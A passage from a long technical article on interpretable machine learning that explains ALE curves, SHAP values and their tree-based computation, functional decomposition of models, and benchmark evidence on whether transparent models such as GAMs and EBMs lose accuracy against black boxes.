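where k runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v. If one interval runs from 50 to 55, a 52-year-old patient enters the calculation as a 50-year-old and as a 55-year-old. In PD, the same patient would enter at every age on the curve.

If the model has a smooth formula, the differences become slopes as the intervals shrink. ALE is then the integral of the average slope, where the average at each age covers only people of about that age. Software uses the differences directly, so the method also works for trees, whose predictions change in jumps.

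The four-record example needs only one interval, from 0 to 1. The differences are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so ALE rises by 2.5, the same as PD. The two methods agree here because x2 takes the values 0 and 1 equally often whatever x1 is. They can differ when the features are correlated.

Apley shows that ALE returns the correct curve if the model is additive in the feature, and Zhu and Apley restate this in 2025. The proof takes one line. For a model g(feature) + h(other features), the difference for any record is

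[g(upper) + h] − [g(lower) + h] = g(upper) − g(lower)

The effects of the record's other features cancel. Adding up the differences leaves g at the current edge minus g at the start, so at the interval edges the ALE curve is g plus a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. Apley contrasts the ALE curve with a simpler plot, which averages the predictions for all records near each feature value, so a feature's curve also includes the effects of any features correlated with it.

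Similarly, if a feature has only a curve of its own and interactions with one other feature at a time, the two-feature version of ALE recovers each interaction correctly, up to functions of the single features.

The guarantee is limited because it applies only where the model is additive in the feature. In that case the feature has its own shape function, as in a GAM, and anyone with access to the model can extract it by the subtraction described earlier for NODE-GAM. PD has the same guarantee. For a black box, the result mainly shows that the method meets a minimum standard, since it doesn't invent a pattern in the one case where the right answer is known.

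ALE is also much faster. With n records, PD needs n runs of the model for each point on the curve, while ALE needs 2n runs in total, however many intervals there are. Apley tested both on US census data for 30,162 people, using a model of 6,000 boosted trees to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. An ALE curve took about 9 seconds, and a PD curve with 100 points took about 9 minutes. A plot of two features took 15 seconds with ALE and 35 minutes with PD, even though the PD grid was coarser. The two methods produced nearly identical plots on this data.

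### Dividing up a single prediction

Shapley values address a problem that came up with the invented patient whose risk was 38%. Age added 15 or 20 percentage points, depending on whether it came before or after blood pressure, and there is no reason to prefer either order. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its players, which amounts to averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which they could join. For this patient, age would get about 17 points and blood pressure about 9, which add up to the full rise from 12% to 38%.

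To apply this to any model, an analyst has to decide what the model predicts when only some of the features are known. Call this v(S), where S is the set of known features. The usual choice in software is to give the features in S the values they have in the record under study, take the other features from each record in the data, and average the predictions. The SHAP value of feature j is then

φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

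Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are two orderings, so each has a weight of one half.

For the record (1,1) in the example, the calculation needs four averages:

- With nothing known, v is the average prediction over the four records, (0 + 0 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.25.
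- With x1 = 1 known, v is 2.5.
- With x2 = 1 known, v is (0 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1.5.
- With both known, v is the prediction itself, 3.

If x1 comes first, it adds 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. If it comes second, it adds 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 1.375. For the record (1,0), v is 1 when only x2 is known and 2 when both are. There x1 contributes 1.25 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1.125. The same steps give the values for all four records.

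| Record (x1, x2) | Prediction | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 | 1.25 plus both values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −1.375 | +0.125 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 2 | +1.125 | −0.375 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 3 | +1.375 | +0.375 | 3 |

In every row, the baseline and the SHAP values add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they show that Shapley values are the only attributions that combine it with two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature gets zero if knowing its value never changes v. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, the feature's SHAP value can't fall.

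Lundberg and colleagues use an older method for explaining trees to illustrate why consistency matters. That method follows a record down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split, so it uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. Suppose a tree computes f and splits on x1 first. For the record (1,1), the method gives x1 1.25 and x2 0.5. A tree that splits on x2 first can compute exactly the same function, but the method then gives x1 1.5 and x2 0.25. On this data, SHAP values are the same for both trees.

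The uniqueness theorem takes v as given, but there is more than one sensible way to define v. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction for records that share the known values, but they usually compute it as if the features were independent, which leads to the procedure in the example. The two versions agree for the four records but can differ when features are correlated, so two analysts can report different Shapley values for the same prediction.

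### Why trees allow fast computation

The formula needs v for every possible set of features. The survey data on mortality has 79 features, so it has 2⁷⁹ sets, about 6 × 10²³. For most models, software has to estimate SHAP values from a sample of these sets. One estimation method is Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it switches features on and off and fits a linear model to the black box's outputs. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the linear model's coefficients equal the Shapley values. The estimates still vary from run to run, so an analyst has to check that they have converged.

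Trees have a structure that makes an exact calculation possible. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe a decision tree as a division of all possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf, with a single constant prediction in each region. TreeExplainer, the software of Lundberg and colleagues, can exploit this in several ways:

- The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the software can handle each tree in a boosted model separately and add the results.
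- Only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect whether a record ends up there. The mortality model has 6,765 trees, and no path in it has more than four splits. For each leaf, then, at most 2⁴ = 16 sets of features make any difference. Since a tree with four levels of splits has at most 16 leaves, the whole model involves fewer than two million combinations.
- The software can find v by walking down the tree. If it reaches a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that fits the record. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way.

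In deeper trees, even a single leaf can have many sets. A path with ten splits, the maximum in the model for hospital procedures, can have 1,024. But the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on how many features a set contains, so the software can keep one running total for each set size instead of listing every set. The computing time then grows as a low power of the tree's size, whereas with the general formula it doubles with every added feature.

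This saves a lot of computing time. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney model precisely, and more than three years to compute its interactions. Other researchers have since produced faster versions, including Fast TreeSHAP and Linear TreeSHAP, both cited in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024).

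Lundberg and colleagues call the results exact. The averaging over orderings is exact, but the weighting of branches is an approximation, because the training records that reached a split don't necessarily resemble the records that share the known values. TreeExplainer also has an option that treats the features as independent, as in the four-record example. TreeExplainer did better overall than other explanation methods on 21 measures of quality, though the researchers had designed the measures themselves.

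### From many records to one plot

A SHAP value explains one prediction, but fast computation makes it practical to explain every record in a dataset. A SHAP dependence plot shows each record as a dot, with the record's value of a feature on the horizontal axis and the feature's SHAP value on the vertical axis.

For x1 in the example, the plot has two dots at x1 = 0, with values of −1.125 and −1.375, and two at x1 = 1, with values of 1.125 and 1.375. The averages are −1.25 and 1.25. PD rises from 0 to 2.5, and subtracting its mean of 1.25 gives the same two numbers. The average SHAP value matches centred PD whenever the features are independent of one another. In real data, few records share the same feature value, so *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) recommends smoothing the dots into a curve.

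The vertical spread between dots at the same value of x1 gives information that a single curve lacks. The two dots at x1 = 1 differ by 0.25 only because x1 interacts with x2. If the model were a GAM with single-feature curves, the dots would have no vertical spread and would lie on the shape function, shifted so that its average is zero.

Lundberg and colleagues found such a spread in the mortality model's plot for systolic blood pressure. Many people in the survey had a reading of 180, but it raised their predicted risk by different amounts. Colouring the dots by age showed that the amounts differed because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. A PD curve for the same model would have had a single height at 180.

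SHAP interaction values separate the effect of x1 alone from its interaction with x2, both of which contribute to the height of a point in the plot. For the record (1,1), the interaction accounts for 0.25 of the prediction, and the method gives half of this to each feature. The SHAP value of x1, 1.375, therefore splits into 1.25 for x1 alone and 0.125 for the interaction. For the record (1,0), the split is 1.25 and −0.125. Plotting only the part for x1 alone removes the spread, because that part is 1.25 for both records.

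In the mortality model, this separation showed how the difference in risk between men and women changes with age. The gap was widest at about age 60, and Lundberg and colleagues think heart disease in men may be the reason. The ordinary SHAP values for sex did not show the pattern clearly, because being male raised the predicted risk at every age.

Plots of individual records also help analysts find rare dangers that a ranking by average effect places near the bottom. A SHAP summary plot gives each feature a row with one dot per person, and a rare but severe effect appears as a long tail of dots far from zero. In the mortality model, the long tails for medical tests extended only towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues infer that people have many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long. An analyst still has to look at a feature's row to notice its tail, and the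 hospital data has 2,185 features.

### One tool for different models

PD, ICE and ALE work with any model that accepts inputs and returns predictions. Asashiba and colleagues say a notable advantage of such methods is that they can compare different kinds of model, though they usually need more computing than methods designed for one kind. A hospital choosing between a neural network, a boosted model and a GAM can draw all three age curves on the same axes, whereas it could not usefully compare the network's weights with the GAM's tables. The curves need a common scale, because one in log-odds and one in probabilities can look different even for the same model.

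The four records show both the value of such a comparison and a danger in it. Suppose an analyst fits a GAM without pairwise terms to the predictions of f, making the squared errors as small as possible. The result is

g = −0.25 + 2.5·x1 + 0.5·x2

The PD curves of f and g for x1 both rise by 2.5, but g's ICE curves all rise by 2.5, while f's rise by 2 or 3. Someone who compared only the PD curves would wrongly conclude that the two models treat x1 the same way.

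The same tools can be used to examine a model that is already in use. Many hospitals and lenders depend on models they can't replace at once. Anyone who can run such a model on altered records can draw its curves without knowing how it works inside. Many outsiders can't run the model this way. ProPublica had COMPAS scores for real defendants but couldn't get scores for invented defendants, so it could not have drawn a PD curve for race or any other variable.

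Lundberg and colleagues tested how explanations could help a hospital monitor a model after installing it. They trained a model to predict procedure length using one year of records, then ran it on the next three years of records as if it were in use. They applied SHAP to the model's error on each procedure instead of to its prediction, so each feature's SHAP value showed how much that feature raised or lowered the error.

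As a test, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 showed clearly when it happened. They also found two problems they hadn't introduced. A temporary configuration fault in the records system had caused a burst of errors linked to general anaesthesia. Information about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had gradually gone from reducing the model's error to increasing it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

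The planted error is weak evidence because the researchers knew which of the 2,185 features to look at, but the other two are more persuasive. They also suggest that post-hoc methods can be useful even when the model isn't a black box. A GAM's squared errors, unlike its predictions, aren't sums of separate contributions, so a hospital that used a GAM would still need something like SHAP to divide the error among the features.

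### Interactions that additive curves leave out

A flexible model can use interactions that nobody thought to specify. Wright and colleagues count this among the main advantages of machine learning, because the researcher only lists the features and the algorithm learns how they combine. The drawbacks they name include heavier computation, less interpretability and a greater risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data.

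The GAM g loses accuracy because it is additive. It predicts −0.25, 0.25, 2.25 and 2.75 for the four records, whose correct values are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so it is off by 0.25 on each. No other choice of single-feature curves gives a smaller squared error on these records.

Apley's census model contains a more realistic case. The two-feature ALE plot for age and weekly working hours shows how the effect of hours at each age differs from the average effect. Going from 35 to 80 hours raises the plotted value by 0.3 at age 25 and lowers it by 0.5 at age 75. The plot leaves out the single-feature curve for hours, which has to be added back to get the total effect. Apley calculates that the log-odds of earning over $50,000 still rise by about 0.6 for a 75-year-old, so the drop in the plot doesn't mean that longer hours make high earnings less likely at that age. By the same arithmetic, the log-odds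 rise by about 1.4 for a 25-year-old. The odds therefore increase by a factor of about 1.8 for the older worker and 4 for the younger one, a difference that a GAM with only single-feature curves can't represent.

An EBM can include the interaction between age and hours as a heat map. The same is true of blood pressure and age, and of the other interactions that Lundberg and colleagues report, since all of them involve two features. The advantage of a black box over an EBM must therefore come from pairs that the EBM's training failed to select, or from interactions among three or more features. Post-hoc curves don't help much with these larger interactions. Apley doesn't expect people to draw ALE plots for three or more features, because such plots are hard to interpret.

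An analyst can at least measure how much the plots miss. Asashiba and colleagues fit the best additive approximation to a black box and divide its average squared error by the variance of the black box's predictions. In the four-record example, the average squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 1.6875, so single-feature curves leave about 4% of the variation unexplained. Zhu and Apley propose a similar check for ALE, which shows whether interactions among three or more features are negligible. A small figure means the plots are a good guide to the model overall, but it is an average, and a patient whose treatment depends on the prediction may be among those for whom the plots are least accurate.

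## The view that both kinds of plot summarise a function

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that SHAP values and the curves of a GAM both come from splitting a model into parts. They offer this as "a partial reconciliation" between post-hoc explanations and transparent models, which they say researchers usually treat as rivals. On this view, a GAM's shape plot and a curve computed from a black box show the same kind of object, and the important question is how much of the model the plot leaves out.

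The proof doesn't settle which kind of model a hospital should use, and Bordt and von Luxburg don't claim it does. They also say they aren't recommending SHAP for every model. Much of the work behind this third position comes from their group at the University of Tübingen, and some of it is very critical of post-hoc explanations.

### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to ordinary statistics. Just as a mean reduces a dataset to one number, an explanation reduces a function of many features to a few numbers, sometimes using a dataset and one particular record. By this definition, SHAP values, a model's error rate on new data and measures of its fairness are all statistics of a function. An average of 2.4 members per household isn't false just because no household has 2.4 members,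 but it can't answer every question about households.

Calling an explanation a statistic therefore doesn't make it useful. For Bordt and colleagues, a statistic has an interpretation only if it captures an intuitive question and the connection between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations, which give an input that would have received a different decision, meet this standard because they answer the question of what would need to change. Feature attributions don't, because many attribution methods are supposed to measure which features matter to a prediction, yet their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing. People can still misread a statistic that has a clear interpretation. Scientists often take a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, when it is the probability of data at least as extreme as theirs if that hypothesis were true.

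Bordt and colleagues write about post-hoc methods in general, but their test is easy to apply to partial dependence (PD). A PD curve passes if the question is about the model's average prediction at age 70, but not if it is about how one patient's prediction would change. The age curve of a GAM without interactions passes for both questions.

### Splitting a model into parts

Functional decomposition means writing a model as a sum of parts that involve more and more features:

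f = constant + one-feature parts + two-feature parts + … + one part with all d features

Any model can be written in this form, because the last part can include whatever the others leave out. A GAM with only single-feature curves stops after the one-feature parts, and an EBM with heat maps stops after the pairs. A black box may need every part. With 10 features there are 1,024 parts, including the constant, which is too many for anyone to look at.

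There are many ways to split the same model, so every method needs a rule. Bordt and von Luxburg show that choosing the function v(S) in the Shapley formula amounts to choosing such a rule. Researchers call the usual choice, which fills in the unknown features from the data, interventional SHAP. Its parts are

constant = v(nothing)

part for age = v(age) − v(nothing)

part for age and cancer = v(age and cancer) − v(age) − v(cancer) + v(nothing)

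and so on. Each part is what a group of features adds beyond the parts of all the smaller groups within it.

The quantity v(age) is the height of the PD curve at the patient's age, so the part for age is the PD curve minus the average prediction. In a GAM without interactions, the same subtraction gives the shape function, shifted so that it averages zero. Both plots show the part for a single feature. These parts and the constant add up to the whole GAM, but in a black box they may omit much of the model. Asashiba and colleagues treat ALE curves as parts of a decomposition too, but ALE uses a different rule and can give a different curve for the same model.

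### What a SHAP value contains

The Shapley formula reveals the features of a record one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each feature adds. When it reveals age, the total gains every part that involves age and otherwise only features already revealed. A part with several features therefore enters the total when the last of them appears, and that feature receives all the credit. Each feature of a pair comes last in half of the orders, and each of three features comes last in a third of them. Averaging over the orders gives

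SHAP value of feature j = fⱼ + ½ × (sum of its two-feature parts) + ⅓ × (sum of its three-feature parts) + … + (1/d) × (the part with all d features)

Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that game theorists already knew a version of this formula. The formula agrees with the four-record example, where the SHAP value of x1 for the record (1,1) was 1.25 plus half of 0.25.

Suppose that for one patient the part for age is +0.6, the part for age and blood pressure is −0.4, and the part for age, blood pressure and sex is +0.3. The SHAP value of age is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. A model with no interactions and an age part of 0.5 would give the same value, so a reader can't tell from the value alone whether the model uses interactions. A feature with strong interactions can even have a SHAP value of zero, for example if it has no part of its own and the parts for two pairs that include it are +0.4 and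 −0.4.

The interaction shares included in SHAP values also cause the vertical spread in a SHAP dependence plot. Bordt and von Luxburg showed this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's income group from the most similar people in the training data. The SHAP values for age formed a cloud around a curve. The researchers then moved interactions out of the age values and into separate terms, first those between two features, then those among up to four, and finally all of them. The cloud narrowed at each stage until the values formed a single curve, which was the part for age.

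In a GAM with only single-feature curves, every interaction part is zero, and the formula reduces to fⱼ. Interventional SHAP therefore returns the GAM's centred shape functions, however strongly the features depend on one another. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training a GAM with InterpretML and running the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. They plotted one feature, a code for the area where a person works, and its SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve, even though the curve moved in steps. If the GAM also has heat maps, ordinary SHAP values no longer lie on a curve, but SHAP interaction values recover both the curves and the heat maps of the decomposition.

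The guarantee doesn't extend to the version of SHAP that averages over records sharing the known values, unless the features are independent. Take the additive model x1 + x2, with normally distributed features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Interventional SHAP gives the first feature the value x1. The other version gives it 1.25·x1 − 0.25·x2, which depends on both features although the model contains no interaction.

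These results also bear on a disagreement about what SHAP measures. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) includes Kernel SHAP among eight methods that approximate a black box locally. Bordt and von Luxburg reply that a Shapley value doesn't depend on how the model behaves near the record. The dispute is partly over the word "local". Kernel SHAP fits a linear model, but to mixtures of the patient's values and other people's, which may be nothing like the patient. Nor is a SHAP value a slope. In a GAM with the pneumonia model's age curve, a 40-year-old would have a SHAP value of −0.27 for age, even though the curve is flat there and being two years older wouldn't change the prediction.

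### How much interaction models use

Bordt and von Luxburg measured how far different models are from being additive. They weighted the number of features in each part by the absolute size of the part:

average degree = average of Σ |S|·|f_S| ÷ average of Σ |f_S|

where |S| is the number of features in part f_S and the averages run over the records. Leaving the constant aside, a GAM with only single-feature curves scores 1. If the one-feature parts had a total size of 0.8 and the pairs 0.2, the score would be 1.2.

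They compared a GAM without interactions, boosted trees, a random forest (which averages many large trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The four datasets covered income, travel, German credit applicants and iris flowers. The GAM predicted fairly well on all four. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM, but models with more interaction weren't reliably more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier used a lot of interaction and tended to predict worse than the GAM.

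That classifier also counts against equating additivity with transparency. Its decomposition is very complicated, but a person can understand a prediction by looking at the few training records that produced it. A high score shows that single-feature curves describe a model badly, but other kinds of explanation may still work well.

The experiment is small, and its method doesn't scale to many features because the researchers calculated v for every possible set of features. That takes 1,024 calculations for 10 features and over a million for 20. Large interactions are also hard to estimate precisely from limited data. The scores therefore don't show how much interaction a black box with hundreds of features would use.

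### When one explanation is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what someone learns from an explanation of a single prediction if they already know the prediction and the type of function the model is, such as a decision tree with at most three levels. Many functions of that type would give the same prediction, and some of those would also give the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the set of functions that match both the prediction and the explanation is strictly less complex than the set that match the prediction.

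They measure the complexity of a set by how well its functions can fit random labels, which is known as its Rademacher complexity. Draw n records, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. With labels σᵢ, the measure is

Rₙ = average, over records and coin tosses, of the largest value of (1/n) × Σᵢ σᵢ·f(xᵢ)

where the largest value is over all functions f in the set. If the explanation lowers Rₙ, it has restricted how the model can behave on other records. Being faithful isn't enough for this. An "explanation" that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but rules nothing out.

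The main result for SHAP is that interventional SHAP values for one record are never informative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. These values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the record. When the features are continuous, other patients almost never share a value exactly, so a deep enough tree can give those patients any predictions and still produce the same SHAP values for the record.

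The same is true of GAMs whose shape functions are trees of any depth. This is consistent with the finding that SHAP recovers a GAM's curves. A SHAP value for a patient aged 43.2 gives the height of the centred age curve at 43.2, but if the curve can jump anywhere, its height at 43.3 could still be anything. A GAM's shape plot avoids this problem because it shows the curve at every age.

SHAP values become informative if the tree has a limited depth and n is large enough. Gradients, which measure how steeply the prediction changes at a point, aren't informative if the model can be any differentiable function, but they are if there are limits on how steep the function can be and how fast its steepness can change. A few explanations are informative even for trees of any depth. One is a rule that guarantees the same decision for everyone in a region, since it describes many possible inputs rather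 than one.

The negative results for SHAP assume continuous features, but a medical column such as asthma has only two values, so many patients share each value and the proof doesn't carry over directly. Analysts also often know how deep a model's trees are, and there is a positive result for limited depth. But that result concerns a single tree, while a boosted model adds up thousands. It also shows only that an explanation reveals something, which might be too little to be useful.

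Günther and colleagues say that combining any number of uninformative explanations can't produce an informative one. By that reasoning, a SHAP dependence plot with a thousand dots establishes nothing about the model's behaviour between the dots unless something limits how abruptly the model can change. They conclude that local explanations in their current form are unlikely to be suitable for auditing or high-risk uses, unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. They don't analyse PD or ALE curves.

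In a follow-up, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the same group (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers supply this missing guarantee. They prove that SHAP values become informative if the provider names a region around the patient and guarantees that the values vary within it by no more than stated amounts. The amounts must be small enough, and the region must have a positive probability of containing a new patient.

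### An additive surrogate with a stated remainder

Analysts can also publish a complicated model's best additive approximation, together with the share of variation it leaves unexplained, which was about 4% in the four-record example. The R package midr, by Asashiba and colleagues, does this with a surrogate made of single-feature curves and optional heat maps for pairs of features.

Asashiba and colleagues tested the package on 2,000 invented records with 10 independent features and an outcome generated by

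y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise

The other five features had no effect. Asashiba and colleagues trained a neural network on these records and approximated it with a surrogate made of 10 curves and 45 heat maps. On the training records, the surrogate left 0.12% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. On 2,000 new records it left 0.53% unexplained, because it had partly overfitted the training records. The researchers therefore warn that a low figure on the training data isn't enough to show that a surrogate is accurate.

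This test was favourable because the formula's only interaction is between two features, so a network that learned it well would be easy to approximate with curves and heat maps. Reporting the error as a share of variance also makes it look small. An unexplained share of 0.53% means the surrogate typically misses the network's prediction by about 7% of the predictions' standard deviation.

Rudin's objection that users don't know where a surrogate goes wrong applies here too. With a figure of 0.53%, the surrogate could be slightly wrong for every record, or exactly right for 99% of records and wrong by 0.73 standard deviations for the other 1%.

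Even if the two models agree on a patient's record, the curves may not show what would happen if the patient were older. SHAP dependence plots have the same weakness because a feature's SHAP value includes only half of each part it shares with one other feature and a third of each part it shares with two. Suppose that making a patient ten years older would raise the part for age by 0.3 and lower the part for age and chest pain during exercise by 0.4. The prediction would fall by 0.1, but the SHAP value of age would rise by 0.1 because it would include only half of the second change. The other half would appear in the plot for chest pain.

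Günther and colleagues report a real case in a model that predicts heart disease. The SHAP values for age rose with age among one patient and their 50 nearest neighbours in the data. When the researchers raised only the age in that patient's record, the predicted risk fell.

They propose drawing a band around the plot to expose such cases. The provider varies the age of every patient in the neighbourhood, records how much each prediction changes, and marks the largest and smallest changes. A doctor can read the curve as roughly the effect of age on the model's prediction for similar patients only when the band is narrow. This answers Rudin's objection better than one figure for the whole dataset, because it shows whether to trust the curve near a particular patient. But the band covers only the patients the provider checked, and the patient has to rely on the provider to check them honestly.

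Rudin's argument that nobody needs a black box once a readable surrogate reproduces it also applies when the remainder is small, because the surrogate is then a GAM, possibly with heat maps. Keeping the black box makes more sense when the remainder is large and improves the predictions, but the additive plots then omit much of what makes the black box better.

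## Whether transparency costs accuracy

Rudin's advice to use transparent models assumes that one of them predicts about as well as the black box. She claims only that an accurate simple model probably exists when outcomes are noisy. Breiman held that accuracy generally requires complex methods. Both claims are about what usually happens, so no single dataset can refute either. Neither claim includes a threshold below which a difference in accuracy stops mattering.

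### Why noise leaves room for a simple model

Researchers call the models that predict almost equally well on the same data the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one crime. In symbols,

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest achievable error + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses, such as two percentage points. By Rudin's argument, noise makes this set large enough that it probably contains a simple model.

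A small calculation shows how noise helps. Suppose the best model makes a yes-or-no prediction for each patient, and a simple model makes the same prediction for 90% of them. For each of the other 10%, the best model is right with probability p, so the simple model is right with probability 1 − p. The simple model's error rate is therefore higher by

10% × [p − (1 − p)] = 10% × (2p − 1)

The simple model loses ten percentage points of accuracy when outcomes are certain (p = 1), but only two when p is 0.6. If ε is two points, the simple model is inside the Rashomon set in the noisy problem and far outside it when outcomes are certain.

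The calculation assumes that some simple model agrees with the best one for 90% of patients. If the outcome depends on combinations of many features, there may be no such model. The result also depends on which patients the two models disagree about. Even when a dataset is noisy overall, the models can disagree about patients with a rare condition whose outcome is nearly certain, and for those patients p is close to 1.

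Rudin's claim is hard to test because even if every transparent model lost in a benchmark, a better one might exist that no algorithm had found. But a hospital can only use models that somebody can train, and benchmarks measure how good those are.

### Seven GAMs and seven common models

Evidence that simple models predict almost as well as complex ones is older than this dispute. Molnar and colleagues cite work by Hand, published more than 15 years before their own, which found that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets.

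*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison focused on GAMs. It compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets, expanding on *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), which covered five GAMs and six common models. Kruschel and colleagues tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 training runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that for tabular data there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability.

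This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It means only that transparent models can also be highly accurate, and a few datasets on which a GAM matches the best black box would be enough to support it, even if GAMs were slightly worse on average or much worse on one dataset in ten. A hospital choosing a model needs an estimate of how much accuracy it would lose, which it can't get from a finding of "no strict trade-off".

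One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, also helped develop IGANN, a GAM built from small neural networks. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), IGANN and the EBM had the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability among the GAMs in the comparison.

### The EBM's place in TabArena

The *TabArena* benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) gives a clearer idea of the size of the gap. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They then ran 16 kinds of model, including the EBM, under three conditions: default settings; tuning, which used the best of up to 201 settings; and ensembling, which used a weighted average of models with different settings.

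The results are ranked by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model's rating depends on how often it beats the others, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. A random forest with default settings is assigned a rating of 1,000. The last column of the table shows how much lower the best method's error was than the model's on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Average shortfall from the best, tuned and ensembled |
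|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |

With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as LightGBM and XGBoost, two of the most widely used black-box models. Tuning and ensembling add 326 Elo points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM. Based on the Elo formula, the best version of RealMLP should beat the best version of the EBM on about 83% of datasets. The EBM beats the random forest both with default settings and after tuning and ensembling.

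The shortfall is easier to interpret than the rating. For yes-or-no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues define the error as 1 minus the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.84, its error is 0.16. An error 14.4% lower would be 0.137, for an AUC of 0.863. But that comparison is with whichever method did best on the test data, which nobody could have identified in advance. RealMLP fell short of the best method by 6.4% on average. Combining the two averages gives RealMLP an AUC of roughly 0.854 on the same dataset, about 0.014 above the EBM.

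Even the score of 1292 may slightly overstate how accurate transparent models are. The software package nodegam averages the log-odds of GAMs so that the result is still a GAM. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a model without exact shape plots, so an ensemble of EBMs isn't automatically transparent. Without the final ensembling step, the tuned EBM scored 1236.

Several of TabArena's creators have a stake in the ranking. One co-wrote RealMLP, which came top. Two co-wrote TabPFNv2, another of the models, and one of the two is affiliated with the company behind it. Three develop AutoGluon, the software that runs all the models. Erickson and colleagues declare these interests and have released their code and results, so others can check the ranking. None of the declared interests involves the EBM, but the team consulted Paul Koch, one of its developers, about how to run it.

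### Foundation models at the top of the table

TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. An analyst gives it the training records and a new patient's record, and it predicts the outcome without further training. In the 2025 results, the tuned and ensembled version had the lowest error on 11 of the 51 datasets, more than any other entry, even though it could handle only 33 of them.

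Later versions of TabPFN have raised the top score further. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the May 2026 version outperforms every other model on TabArena, including tuned ensembles, without any tuning. A commercial version that uses more computation on each problem leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, an expected win rate of at least 76%. On the largest datasets (10,000 to 100,000 rows), it leads by 420 points, an expected win rate of about 92%. Its lead over the EBM should be larger, since the EBM was not the strongest rival.

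Prior Labs makes and sells these models, so the margins need independent confirmation. The ranking also changes quickly. AIMultiple, an industry-analyst site, already lists TabPFN-3.5 and puts a competitor, LimiX-2, ahead on some kinds of data.

These models weaken the argument from noise a little. Analysts judge how noisy a problem is partly by the errors the best models still make. If a new model makes fewer errors on the same data, some of what looked like noise was a pattern that earlier models missed. A simple model then has to match a lower error to stay in the Rashomon set.

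They are also further from transparency than boosted trees are. Each prediction depends on the entire training table, which the network processes again or stores in compressed form. Anyone who wants a shape plot has to compute it afterwards. Prior Labs advertises SHAP calculations up to 120 times faster for this.

### A gap in intensive care

On some medical data the difference in accuracy is large enough to matter. Chang and colleagues compared models on ten datasets, including MIMIC-II, which contains 24,508 intensive-care records with 17 features. About 12% of the patients died. On this dataset, a random forest reached an AUC of 0.860, while an EBM without interactions reached 0.834.

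The EBM ranks 16.6% of pairs wrongly and the random forest 14.0%, so the forest's error is about 16% lower. This gap is close to the EBM's average shortfall of 14.4% in TabArena. A unit that used the scores to decide which patients to watch most closely would have a reason to prefer the forest.

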